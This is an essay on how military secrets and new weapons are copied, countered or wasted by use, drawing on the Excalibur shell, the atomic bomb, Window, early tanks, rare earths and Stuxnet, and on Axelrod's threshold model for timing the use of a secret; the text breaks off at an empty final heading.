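In Ukraine, some American weapons lost most of their accuracy within weeks or months of arriving. The Excalibur is an artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E (2014), described it as accurate to within ten metres. GPS signals are very weak at ground level, and a transmitter near the front can drown them out. A jammed shell has to rely on inertial sensors, which estimate its position from its own motion, with errors that grow during flight.

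The Washington Post reported in 2024, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that more than half of the Excalibur shells fired in early 2023 hit their targets, but fewer than one in ten did several months later. Daniel Patt, a former official of the Pentagon's research agency, gave Congress a steeper decline in *Too Critical to Fail* (2024), from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks, a figure he credited to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research centre. The two accounts may cover different periods or define a hit differently. The Ukrainian figures came from direct observation, but they are less certain towards the end, when, according to the study, crews fired far fewer shells and nobody saw where many of them landed. In both accounts the hit rate fell by more than four-fifths. Ukrainian gunners, who had to do time-consuming calculations before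 each shot, largely stopped using the shell, and the United States stopped sending it.

The Excalibur's decline was fast because Russia had built the countermeasure before the weapon arrived. GPS guidance was no secret, and the Russian army had spent years buying equipment to jam it. The Excalibur had earned its reputation against earlier enemies of the United States, who mostly lacked such equipment. The Serbs had to improvise against the F-117 with a missile designed before stealth aircraft existed, whereas the Russians in Ukraine mainly had to learn where the new weapons were being fired and adjust their jammers.

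The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, shows that a countermeasure can itself be countered. Ukraine first used the bombs in February 2023, when the Russians did not expect them. Within weeks, jamming was making some miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Leaked American documents discussed in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* pointed to the same problem. The manufacturer delivered a version more resistant to jamming in May, but the Russians increased their jamming over the summer, and accuracy was lowest in July. The Washington Post still reports a hit rate above 60 per cent for much of the year.

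How long a weapon stays useful depends partly on how fast its owner can adapt it. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers achieved about 50 per cent efficiency, while units that waited for a company to change the software struggled to reach 20 per cent. He said a new weapon's peak effectiveness lasts about two weeks. That can't be a general rule, since nearly 90 per cent of the GBU-39 bombs that Ukraine received from November 2023 struck their targets, according to the same Ukrainian assessments that recorded the Excalibur's decline. Even so, Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that were working in 2024 to become less effective within a year.

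### What wreckage is worth to an imitator

The Serbs put parts of the F-117 in a Belgrade museum. They also reportedly gave pieces to Russia, and Mahnken writes that Russian scientists purportedly used them to improve air defences against stealth aircraft. Press reports in 2011 said Chinese agents had bought fragments from local farmers, but nobody has confirmed this.

The wreck of the F-117 contained samples of the coating and showed how Lockheed had joined the panels. The aircraft's shape had been public since 1988. Even a perfect copy would have given Russia or China a design from the 1970s. Lockheed had used flat panels only because it lacked computers that could calculate reflections from curved surfaces, and by 1999 the United States was flying the B-2 bomber, which has curved surfaces.

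In May 2011, during the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, a helicopter of a previously unknown type crashed in the compound. The raiders blew up most of it, but the tail survived outside the wall. Photographs published worldwide show a covered rotor hub and an unusual shape, evidently meant to reduce noise and radar reflection. Newspapers later reported that Pakistan had let Chinese engineers examine the tail before returning it, which both governments denied. No public evidence shows that access to the tail sped up anyone's research.

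In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, and President Barack Obama publicly asked for it back. An Iranian engineer told a reporter that Iran had captured the drone by feeding it false GPS signals until it landed in the wrong place, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran has since shown several drones of the same shape, and in February 2018 Israel shot down one that Israeli officials described as modelled on the RQ-170. The shape is the easiest part to copy, and it is unknown whether Iran reproduced the sensors or the materials that make the original hard to detect.

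### A simple drone copied by a superpower

Iran's own Shahed-136 is much easier to copy. It is a small propeller-driven aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes. Russia began launching large numbers of them at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, which left plenty of wreckage to study. On 28 February 2026 the United States used its version of the drone, the LUCAS, in combat for the first time, against Iran.

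The Americans first copied Iran's Shahed drone to practise defending against it, then turned the copy into a weapon. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, traces the LUCAS to the FLM 136, a target drone that the Arizona company SpektreWorks made to imitate the Shahed in training. The FLM 136 is a loose copy. It weighs at most 180 pounds at take-off, far less than a Shahed, and carries up to 40 pounds for about 500 miles.

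The Shahed was worth copying because it was cheap. Simkins gives a price of about $35,000 for either the Shahed or its American copy, and roughly $4 million for a Patriot interceptor, so a defender who fires one interceptor at each drone spends more than 100 times as much as the attacker. The design didn't require years of research, so the three and a half years between Russia's first large attacks and the American debut probably reflect how long the Pentagon took to want a cheap, expendable drone.

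### Why complex weapons resist copying

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two Italian scholars of military technology, argue that cases like the Shahed are now the exception among major weapons. Their article *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) argues that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that the performance of the best ones has become harder to copy, despite globalisation and computer espionage. They reject the common assumption that a rising state can catch up cheaply by borrowing from the leader.

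The Gillis compare two rivalries. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's answer, the J-20, followed 12 years later, in 2017. The Gillis wrote in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even then China lagged in jet engines and aerospace software. They point out that an engine with a 0.1 per cent probability of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

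A complex weapon can be harder to copy because an imitator has more parts to get right. If the imitator has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each part right, and the parts are independent, a weapon with 50 critical parts has about a 95 per cent chance (0.999 to the 50th power) of working first time. With 1,000 parts the chance is 37 per cent, and with 5,000 it is below 1 per cent. Real engineers test and correct their mistakes, so copying is easier than this calculation implies, but every correction takes time and requires somebody who understands why the part failed. Much of that understanding is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and can't fully write it down. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and his co-authors as saying that such knowledge "can hardly be stolen".

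The journal that published the argument also carried an exchange with two critics, *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). One difficulty with the argument is that an imitator may not need to equal the original to succeed. An essay in China-US Focus argues that by imitating American equipment China can save money and produce new hardware faster and in larger quantities, and a slightly worse fighter in large numbers may be enough to win near China's own coast. China has since built well over 200 J-20s, by outside estimates.

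The comparison also mixes the weapon's complexity with the imitator's industrial capacity. Germany in 1906 was a leading industrial power, whereas China in the 1990s was still learning to make good engines of any kind. 2014 testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it obtained by spying. By that account, stolen designs become useful once a country can manufacture them, so the protection that the Gillis describe weakens as a rival's industry matures. That protection is weaker still for exposed computer code, which others can sometimes reuse directly.

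The argument that complex weapons are hard to copy holds up best as a claim about delay. A rival that glimpses such a weapon, or even obtains a piece of one, can seldom build it soon. The hardest case for this argument is the Soviet atomic bomb, because the Soviets matched a vast American industrial effort in four years.

### The atomic bomb

No countermeasure could stop an atomic bomb once it was falling, so the obvious response was to copy it. Its first use also showed every government, more convincingly than any laboratory could have, that such a bomb could be built and would work. A state that knows this can commit money and people without fearing that the whole project is a mistake.

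On 11 June 1945, seven scientists who had worked on the bomb at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a memorandum opposing its use in a surprise attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) considered what would follow if nations could agree to control nuclear weapons and what would follow if they could not. If they could, it argued that an unannounced attack would destroy the trust an agreement required. The scientists preferred to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

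The Franck Report argued that the case for early use of the atomic bomb was even weaker if international agreement was impossible. It expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level, while the United States needed five or six to build a substantial stockpile. The report therefore favored delaying the race and letting other nations enter it reluctantly, by guesswork, without knowing for certain that the "thing does work". By this reasoning, even a harmless demonstration would come too early.

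The committee did not believe that secrecy could last, because Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, whatever the Americans concealed. Silence could, however, delay their decision to make an all-out effort. The committee also admitted that silence could backfire. If Congress would not pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen, leaks might start the arms race while American development stalled.

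Four senior physicists, Compton, Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, answered on 16 June 1945 in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*. They reported that their colleagues disagreed with one another, and sided with those who wanted to save American lives by using the bomb at once. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, but they wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, France and China beforehand that it had made considerable progress on the bomb. Their two-page report does not address the argument about delaying an arms race. On 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the committee advising the government on the bomb agreed that the United States should use it as soon as possible and without warning.

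Neither group knew how much the Soviets had already learned. By early 1942 a Soviet physicist had noticed that American journals were no longer printing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred a secret project from this silence and wrote to Stalin, as The New York Review of Books recounts. By then Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report that judged a bomb feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944, later gave the Soviets a sketch of the American bomb with its dimensions and explained implosion, the use of ordinary explosives to squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. He also reported the planned date of the first test.

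The Soviet leaders did not act on this urgently. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of research by the historian David Holloway, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer as explaining that Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected the reports were disinformation meant to lure the country into huge spending on work with no future. After Hiroshima, that suspicion was untenable. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked. By 1950, the CIA thought that as many as 460,000 people might be working on the bomb.

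Spies had told the Soviets how the bomb worked, and Hiroshima convinced Soviet leaders that building one was worth the cost. On 12 August 1945 the Americans published an official history, the Smyth Report. According to the Nuclear Museum, it set out the basic physical processes and named the main production sites. The report left out implosion, but Fuchs had already told the Soviets about it.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a near-exact copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date without espionage, while the Nuclear Museum estimates that espionage saved between six months and two years. Nobody can give a similar figure for how much the bombing of Hiroshima sped up the Soviet program. The Franck Report was right that the all-out effort would follow the first use, and its estimate of three or four years was close. But Holloway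 thinks that Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case, and Fuchs would have gone on reporting. Delaying the bomb's use would have prolonged Beria's doubts for an unknown, perhaps short, time.

The hydrogen bomb is a closer test of what a rival learns from an explosion alone. The United States set off its first full-scale device on 1 November 1952. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) reports Russian evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from it, though it made their work more urgent. Fuchs's information helped little this time. It described an early American design that did not work, which Soviet scientists pursued until early 1954. He had also passed on the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel, which was central to the design that did work, but neither side understood how to use it in the late 1940s.

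## When to use a secret that its use may destroy

The Franck committee wanted to delay the first use of the atomic bomb because of what other governments would learn from it. The four physicists who answered thought the lives at stake in the summer of 1945 mattered more. Holders of smaller secrets face the same choice more often. A navy that has broken an enemy's code can use that knowledge to save this week's convoy, or save it for next year's invasion and risk that the enemy changes the code before then.

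Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, worked out a general rule for when to use such secrets. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), he grouped broken codes, double agents, spies and new weapons together because using them usually risks revealing them. In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev extended the model to attacks on computer networks in *Timing of cyber conflict*. The mathematics is not specific to computers, so the rule can be tried on older secrets too.

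### The threshold rule

The model divides time into periods, for instance years. At the start of each period the holder learns the current stakes, s, meaning what it would gain by using the secret now. It doesn't know what the stakes will be later, but it knows how often stakes of each size come up. Three other numbers matter:

- persistence, P, the probability that the secret will still work next period if the holder does not use it now;
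- survival after use, S, the same probability if the holder does use it;
- the discount factor, w, which is the present worth of a gain that arrives one period later. With w at 0.9, a gain of 10 next year counts as 9 today.

Let V be the value of the secret, the total gain that a sensible holder can expect from it over all periods, before learning the current stakes. A holder that uses the secret now gets s at once and keeps the secret with probability S, so its position is worth s + wSV. A holder that waits gets nothing now and keeps the secret with probability P, which is worth wPV. Using it is the better choice when s + wSV is at least wPV, or

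s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from exposure. P − S is the risk of exposure that use adds to the existing risk, and V is what the holder stands to lose. If use adds no risk, the expected loss is zero and the holder should use the secret at every opportunity. Nothing on the right depends on the current stakes, so the holder can set a threshold for use, T, in advance and act whenever the stakes reach it. Axelrod proved that a rule of this form is the best possible for this type of model, though not for a broader class of models.

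To find T the holder needs V, and V in turn depends on T. Write Pr(s ≥ T) for the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G(T) for the average stake when they do. Each period the holder either uses the secret or keeps it, so

V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

The holder can now try each possible threshold and pick the one with the highest V.

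### Stakes on a die

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with a die, so each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. If w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, using the secret halves its chance of lasting another year. If the holder uses it whenever the stakes are 3 or more, Pr(s ≥ T) is 2/3 and G(T) is 4.5. The numerator is then 3 and the denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so V is about 5.77.

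The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a die whose faces pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

| Lowest face on which the holder uses the secret | V when faces pay 1 to 6 | V when faces pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| Second | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| Third | 5.77 | 19.2 |
| Fourth | 5.43 | 20.3 |
| Fifth | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| Sixth | 2.94 | 15.7 |

With ordinary stakes, the best policy is to use the secret on a roll of 3 or more. The rule derived above gives the same answer, because the loss from exposure is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, slightly more than the gain from a roll of 2. With doubling stakes, the loss rises to 0.9 × 0.4 × 20.3, or about 7.3. The holder should then wait for stakes of at least 8, which means passing up half of all opportunities instead of a third.

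Three things therefore favour patience: low survival after use, high persistence, and a few rare events that matter far more than the rest. With P fixed at 0.8, a holder whose S is 0.4 should wait for a 3, but at 0.7 it should use the secret on any roll. Persistence matters because a secret that will probably be gone next year is worth using on almost anything today. Axelrod and Iliev explain the early use of the Stuxnet worm against Iran partly in this way, and expect a faster search for software flaws to lower thresholds generally. A thief with stolen card numbers has no reason to wait, because the stakes vary little from week to week.

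A rival that has shown little in minor disputes may be saving its best secrets for a major one, so its behaviour when the stakes are low gives a potential victim a poor guide to what it can do. Axelrod suggested in 1979 that leaders tend to be overconfident in predicting an opponent's behaviour just when the stakes become large. He also credited a colleague with pointing out that long periods of peace weaken the case for waiting. If a secret loses value as time passes and important events are years apart, much of that value may disappear before the next one.

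### Guessing the inputs

Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist then at the University of Kent, objected that nobody can put real numbers into the formula, because the probabilities are guesses and the stakes are close to unmeasurable. He also noticed that "in the case studies the variables never get values", so Axelrod and Iliev never apply their equation to a real event. He still found the concepts useful, because one can sensibly ask whether persistence or survival went up or down in a given case.

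The objection is correct about the case studies, but the table suggests that a bad guess about the probabilities often loses little. A holder who acts on a 2 when it should have waited for a 3 loses less than 1 per cent of the secret's value. Axelrod and Iliev also calculated values for secrets whose S is half their P. A holder who believes that P is 0.4 should use such a secret on any roll. If P is really 1, this policy yields 6.36, against 7.69 for waiting for a 4, a loss of about 17 per cent. Excessive patience can lose much more. In the ordinary game, holding out for a 6 loses about half the value.

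Measuring the stakes is a more serious difficulty, since an admiral can't easily tell whether saving a convoy is a 3 or an 8. In war, the holder also often creates the stakes, which the model assumes are outside the holder's control. The British maintained German intelligence's trust in their network of double agents, then used the network to mislead the Germans about the Normandy landings. The Allies had chosen the time and place of the landings, so their planners didn't have to guess when the stakes would be high.

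Axelrod's original article used a different die game, in which waiting cost the player money. The best policy was again to act on a 3 or more, which won $8.25 on average. Acting on any roll won an average of $7, while waiting for a 6 lost an average of $3. Axelrod admitted that these averages do not show the risk of running out of money before a good roll comes. The British air force had to weigh losses from waiting when it kept a defence against German radar in storage while the Germans shot down its bombers.

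### Window over Hamburg

Window was the British code name for strips of paper backed with aluminium foil and cut to about half the wavelength of the radar they were meant to confuse. Strips of that length reflect radio waves strongly, so a falling bundle looks much like an aircraft on a radar screen. The Germans had their own version, called Düppel. Each side feared that the other would copy the technique, and neither used it. Although the Germans knew the principle, they had not built a defence against it.

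In April 1942 the British chiefs of staff approved Window for use over Germany. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it would work against the radar in British night fighters as well as against ground radar. If German bombers dropped it, British cities might lose much of their protection at night. The chiefs withdrew their permission.

The secret of Window was already leaking. Airmen gossiped about it, and the *Daily Mirror* printed a cartoon inspired by it, to the dismay of the air staff. In October 1942 British scientific intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the idea. Henry Tizard, a scientist who had helped to create Britain's radar defences, thought this meant Britain should use Window immediately. But he was not at the meeting on 4 November to discuss it. The head of Fighter Command was still worried about his night fighters, Bomber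 Command's representative did not press for Window, and those present postponed its use again.

By the spring of 1943 the air staff estimated that Window would save about a third of the bombers that the Germans were shooting down. Attendees at a conference on 2 April heard that factories were making too little of it, and in the wrong size, but still recommended using it from 1 May. The chiefs of staff postponed it further, until after the invasion of Sicily. On 15 July Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, was still worried about what German bombers might do in return. Churchill took responsibility for the decision, and the air force received permission to begin on 23 July.

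Bomber Command first dropped Window on the following night, 24 July, when it sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg. Window worked at once. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter from a history of the Royal Air Force, describes searchlights wandering about the sky, gunners firing without aiming properly, and a German controller complaining over the radio that he could not follow any of the bombers. Bomber Command lost only twelve aircraft, or 1.5 per cent. In its last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window, it had lost 6.1 per cent, a rate that would have meant losing about 48 aircraft that night. The raids of the next ten days killed around 40,000 people in the city, most of them in a firestorm on the night of 27 July.

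Comparisons over longer periods show a smaller but still large effect. The Government of Canada's official history *The Bomber War* puts the loss rate on major raids at 5.4 per cent in June 1943. Weapons and Warfare gives 4.9 per cent for the three months before Hamburg and 2.9 per cent for 24 July to 16 August.

The advantage shrank quickly. Over the four big Hamburg raids the loss rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 2.2, then about 3.5 and then 4, although violent thunderstorms contributed to the losses on the last night. In three raids on Berlin between 23 August and 4 September the British lost 125 aircraft in 1,669 sorties, or 7.5 per cent. Berlin was a longer flight over better defended country, so this figure overstates the German recovery. For all major raids on Germany from the first Hamburg attack to mid-November, the rate was 4.1 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in the preceding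 campaign against the Ruhr.

The Germans recovered so fast partly because they had begun to change their methods before Window appeared. Their standard system kept each night fighter inside a fixed box, where a controller with ground radar steered it towards one bomber at a time. Window made that nearly impossible. But Major Hajo Herrmann had already been experimenting with single-engined fighters that needed no radar and hunted over the target by the light of fires and searchlights. According to the Government of Canada's history, they fought in strength on the night of 3 July, three weeks before Hamburg. By the second Hamburg raid, controllers had stopped directing fighters to individual bombers and were broadcasting a running commentary on the position and height of the whole stream. Around the end of the year, the Germans began using a new airborne radar, SN-2, which the existing type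 of Window hardly affected.

German bombers began dropping their own version of Window over England in October, about eleven weeks after Britain first used it over Hamburg. Britain had delayed its use for fifteen months for fear that Germany would copy it, but the copy did little harm because Germany had too few bombers left to exploit it and newer British night-fighter radars were harder to confuse.

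The threshold rule leaves out what the British feared most, which was that Germany would use Window over England. They worried less that it would stop working over Germany. To include this fear, let c be the damage that the enemy will do with the same device because the holder used it first. The rule then becomes s ≥ w(P − S)V + c. In 1940, with German bombers over London every night, c would have been enormous. By June 1943 the Air Ministry thought that Germany could send at most 75 to 100 long-range bombers against Britain in one night, while Bomber Command was sending several hundred at a time against Germany. Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, estimated that using Window from April to mid-July would have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones.

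Portal's figure is probably too high, because it assumes that Window would have saved a third of the losses throughout those months, but the Germans adapted within weeks. Given the state of production, a decision in November 1942 also would not have put the strips over Germany immediately. Even so, the case for waiting was weak by then, because the Germans knew the secret, their bomber force was shrinking, and the British force was growing. In the model's terms, the stakes were rising and the harm from exposure was falling.

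Axelrod and Iliev leave this kind of interaction for future work. In their model P is a fixed number, but the chance that Window or Düppel would stay useful depended on what the other side decided to do. If both sides used the device, the side with more bombers would gain. That gave a German commander in 1943 an excellent reason to keep Düppel secret, and the longer the British hesitated, the longer they went without the benefit of their growing superiority in bombers.

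### Tanks on the Somme

The British army first used tanks on 15 September 1916, in an attack between Flers and Courcelette during the battle of the Somme. About a third of the 49 tanks available broke down or got stuck before reaching their starting positions, and more failed soon afterwards. The rest helped the infantry take the village of Flers and badly frightened some of the defenders, but the army did not break through.

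In a paper written that February, Ernest Swinton, one of the officers behind the tank, had argued against using the machines in small numbers as they came off the production line. He wanted to keep them secret until the army had enough for one large combined attack. Winston Churchill, who had sponsored the early work, and David Lloyd George, then secretary of state for war, also thought it wrong to reveal the tank for so little gain. French officials asked the British to wait until their own tanks were ready in 1917. Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, refused. He hoped that the September attack might be decisive and did not want to fight it without a weapon that could save infantrymen's lives.

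On 20 November 1917 the British attacked at Cambrai with more than 400 tanks on firm ground and advanced several miles in a day, further than they had managed in months of fighting elsewhere. Swinton's supporters argued that the shock might have been far greater if an attack like that had been the enemy's first sight of a tank.

Yet the Germans had known about tanks for fourteen months by then, and Cambrai still surprised them. Their own tank, the A7V, did not fight until March 1918, and they completed only about twenty. They found countermeasures sooner, including armour-piercing bullets, wider trenches and field guns placed to fire directly at tanks. But the small, clumsy attacks of 1916 and early 1917 also gave many German officers the partly mistaken impression that the tank was not much of a threat. In April 1917 they captured two at Bullecourt and found that armour-piercing bullets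 went through the plating. These were training tanks with unhardened armour, and the bullets were much less effective against the Mark IV tanks that arrived that summer.

The tank also depended less on secrecy than a broken code does, because it could cross barbed wire and resist ordinary bullets whether or not the enemy expected it. It therefore kept much of its value after use, and by the threshold rule a holder should be willing to use such a secret when the stakes are moderate. Haig gave up the terror of the first encounter, which no army could have preserved for long once hundreds of crews and thousands of factory workers knew about the machine.

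Haig's defenders add that the army needed a battle to learn how to use tanks. After September 1916 the designers abandoned the Mark I's pair of trailing steering wheels, and later moved the fuel away from the crew. Commanders learned to inspect the ground beforehand and to train infantry alongside the machines. Days after the attack Haig asked for a thousand more tanks. In 1870 the French had fielded the mitrailleuse with crews who had hardly seen it fire, and a mass attack by untried tanks in 1917 might have repeated that failure on a larger scale.

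To add learning to the model, suppose that using the weapon once raises its later value from V to V′, because its crews gain experience. The rule becomes s ≥ w(PV − SV′). If SV′ is larger than PV, the holder should use the weapon even for no immediate gain. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, experience would have to double the weapon's value to justify that. Such an improvement is plausible for a machine that broke down on the way to its first battle, but not for something as well concealed as a broken code, which intelligence staff can practise with in private.

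The critics' best argument is about the number of tanks, which is also missing from the model. Haig could gain only so much with forty-nine tanks, however important the battle was, and the possible gain would have grown every month as the factories delivered more. A growing stock is therefore a reason to wait, separate from S, P and the rarity of great events. But British factories were slow. The army had only about 60 tanks at Arras in April 1917, so waiting for a few hundred would have taken until about a year after the Somme. The army could have found some of the mechanical faults on a long drive across rough ground in England and dug trenches and craters there to practise on, but it could hardly have reproduced a German barrage. On balance the evidence favours early use, though perhaps not on ground that months of shelling had torn up.

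### China's rare earths

Axelrod and Iliev chose rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, electronics and cars, as their example of a resource used too early. On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. On 21 September China stopped exporting rare earths. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports, and Japan bought half of them. Japan released the captain within three days.

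Importers knew of China's dominance but had not taken seriously the possibility that China would use it against them. In the model's terms, the leverage had high persistence, because other countries were content to close their own mines and buy cheaply from China. Axelrod and Iliev thought that its survival after use was very low. Once importers had seen the danger, they paid for production elsewhere, and China "lost their ability to coerce again in the same way". A resource like that should be saved for a dispute with much higher stakes than one over a fishing captain.

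Later events have not supported that judgement. Fifteen years after China supposedly lost its leverage, it used that leverage against a stronger opponent for larger stakes. In April 2025, after the United States sharply raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. Within weeks carmakers in several countries were short of magnets. Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki interrupted production of one of its models in Japan. In October China announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which the United States reduced some tariffs and suspended a new export restriction of its own.

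Importers had responded to the 2010 shock, but most did not keep it up. Prices soared and then collapsed, and Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. China's share of mining fell to around 70 per cent, but it kept about 90 per cent of refining, which is harder to build up and pollutes heavily, and most magnet manufacturing. Japan did more than others. It helped finance the Australian producer Lynas and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60, which still left Suzuki exposed.

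Axelrod and Iliev seem to have set S too low, and this affects their verdict, because China lost little by using its leverage over a minor dispute if that leverage was likely to survive. They were writing about three years after the event, when new mines were opening and the importers' effort looked more durable than it was. They had assumed that a country that sees a weakness will fix it. But alternative supplies cost more than Chinese ones every year, while the memory of a two-month interruption fades. An enemy is more likely to fix a weakness if a single change is enough, such as replacing a code or repairing software.

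What China did in 2010 is also in some doubt. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and some scholars who examined Japanese trade figures found no uniform drop in shipments at the time. China had also cut its export quotas for all countries that summer, before the collision. If the halt was partial or badly coordinated, the episode is weaker evidence about deliberate timing, however one interprets it.

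### Using a secret without being noticed

Under the threshold rule, the holder either uses the secret or keeps it. Often the holder can also use it so sparingly that the enemy blames luck. Wartime commanders did this with Ultra by passing up some opportunities and inventing cover stories for those they took. They gave up part of the gain to raise S, which Axelrod and Iliev treat as fixed.

*Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang 2024) models a target that grows suspicious. In each period, an informed player can guess the target's move correctly and win 1, or miss on purpose and win nothing. The target doesn't know how well informed the player is, so it starts with an estimate of the player's chance of guessing right and revises that estimate after every result. When the estimate passes a fixed limit, the target ends the game for good.

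A patient player should take every success that keeps the estimate within the limit, then miss deliberately for long enough to earn the next one. An impatient player should win until the target breaks off. If the target tolerates one success in m + 1 attempts, the player must miss m times for each further success. Wang shows that going on indefinitely is worthwhile if wᵐ + wᵐ⁺¹ is greater than 1, where w is the discount factor. With w at 0.9, the sum is 1.01 for m = 6 and 0.91 for m = 7, so the player should keep up the pretence against a target that tolerates one success in seven, but not one in eight. At some intermediate levels of patience, the best plan is to miss a few times to lull the target, then take two successes in a row and accept the end of the game.

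Every success in this game is worth the same, so the game omits the varying stakes that are central to Axelrod's model. Wang suggests that with unequal rewards the player should sometimes miss even when a success would be safe, to save the target's tolerance for a larger reward. The target also follows a mechanical rule and never considers the possibility of deception. Wang concedes that a real opponent would probably notice a run of failures that regularly ended in a success.

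## Cyberweapons as secrets that expire unused

The British could leave Window in storage for fifteen months and still confuse German radar with it. A cyberweapon may not keep working that long. It exploits a weakness in the target's software or equipment, which the target keeps changing for reasons unrelated to the weapon.

The most valuable weaknesses are zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. A zero-day can become useless while its holder waits. A researcher elsewhere may find the same flaw and report it, or the software's maker may remove it by accident while rewriting the program. The target may also buy newer computers, or rearrange its plant so that an attack designed for the old layout no longer works. All of this can happen without the enemy suspecting anything. In Axelrod's threshold rule, these dangers lower persistence, so the holder risks losing the secret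 by waiting. A secret with a persistence of 0.8 a year has only about one chance in three of lasting five years (0.8 to the fifth power).

### Stuxnet

In the 2000s Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, metal cylinders that spin uranium gas about a thousand times a second. They used an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen, and they often broke. Iran coped by building replacements faster than the machines failed and fitting valves that cut off a broken centrifuge so its neighbours could keep running. The United States and Israel set out to make the centrifuges fail more often by tampering with the computers that controlled them. Analysts later named their malware Stuxnet.

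The attackers behind Stuxnet wanted to slow Iran's enrichment long enough to bring the country back to negotiations, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (May 2026). In November 2005 they registered internet addresses for controlling the program, and early the next year they tested it in the United States. President George W. Bush saw the results and approved the operation. In the autumn of 2007 a Dutch agent secretly installed Stuxnet on machines in Iran.

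*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reconstructed this first version for the American security company Symantec. The malware closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while showing the operators recorded readings from normal running. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argues that the attackers meant to wear the machines out slowly, because a few extra breakages looked like the trouble Iranian engineers already had. The attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the engineers would have investigated and probably found the cause.

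The makers had programmed the first version to stop spreading on 4 July 2009, and they finished its successor twelve days before that. The new version ran the centrifuges about a third too fast for fifteen minutes, then roughly a month later slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up to speed. It could also copy itself across local networks and from USB sticks. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* lists four zero-days in Microsoft Windows among the worm's methods, along with stolen digital certificates that made parts of it look like legitimate software.

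A small Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. Axelrod and Iliev, writing in 2014, said it had escaped detection for 17 months. But somebody had submitted a copy of the earlier version to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, 31 months before VirusBlokAda's report, and no antivirus company had understood what it was.

Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage Stuxnet did. The usual figure is 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges that were running. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, relied on reports by international inspectors, who counted centrifuges but could not see why they failed. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, after the number installed had reached 8,692. The timing is consistent with Stuxnet, but up to a tenth of such centrifuges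 failed each year anyway, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months.

American officials gave a different date. In the newspaper account quoted by *Olympische Spiele*, a German article, nearly 1,000 centrifuges stopped a few weeks after the worm's discovery, which would be the summer of 2010. The inspectors' counts are better evidence because they were made at the time, while the officials were looking back two years later. Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from about six months, in Axelrod and Iliev's article, to two years, in Langner's. Iran had some 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, so even destroying every running machine would not have ended the programme.

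### What Stuxnet gave away

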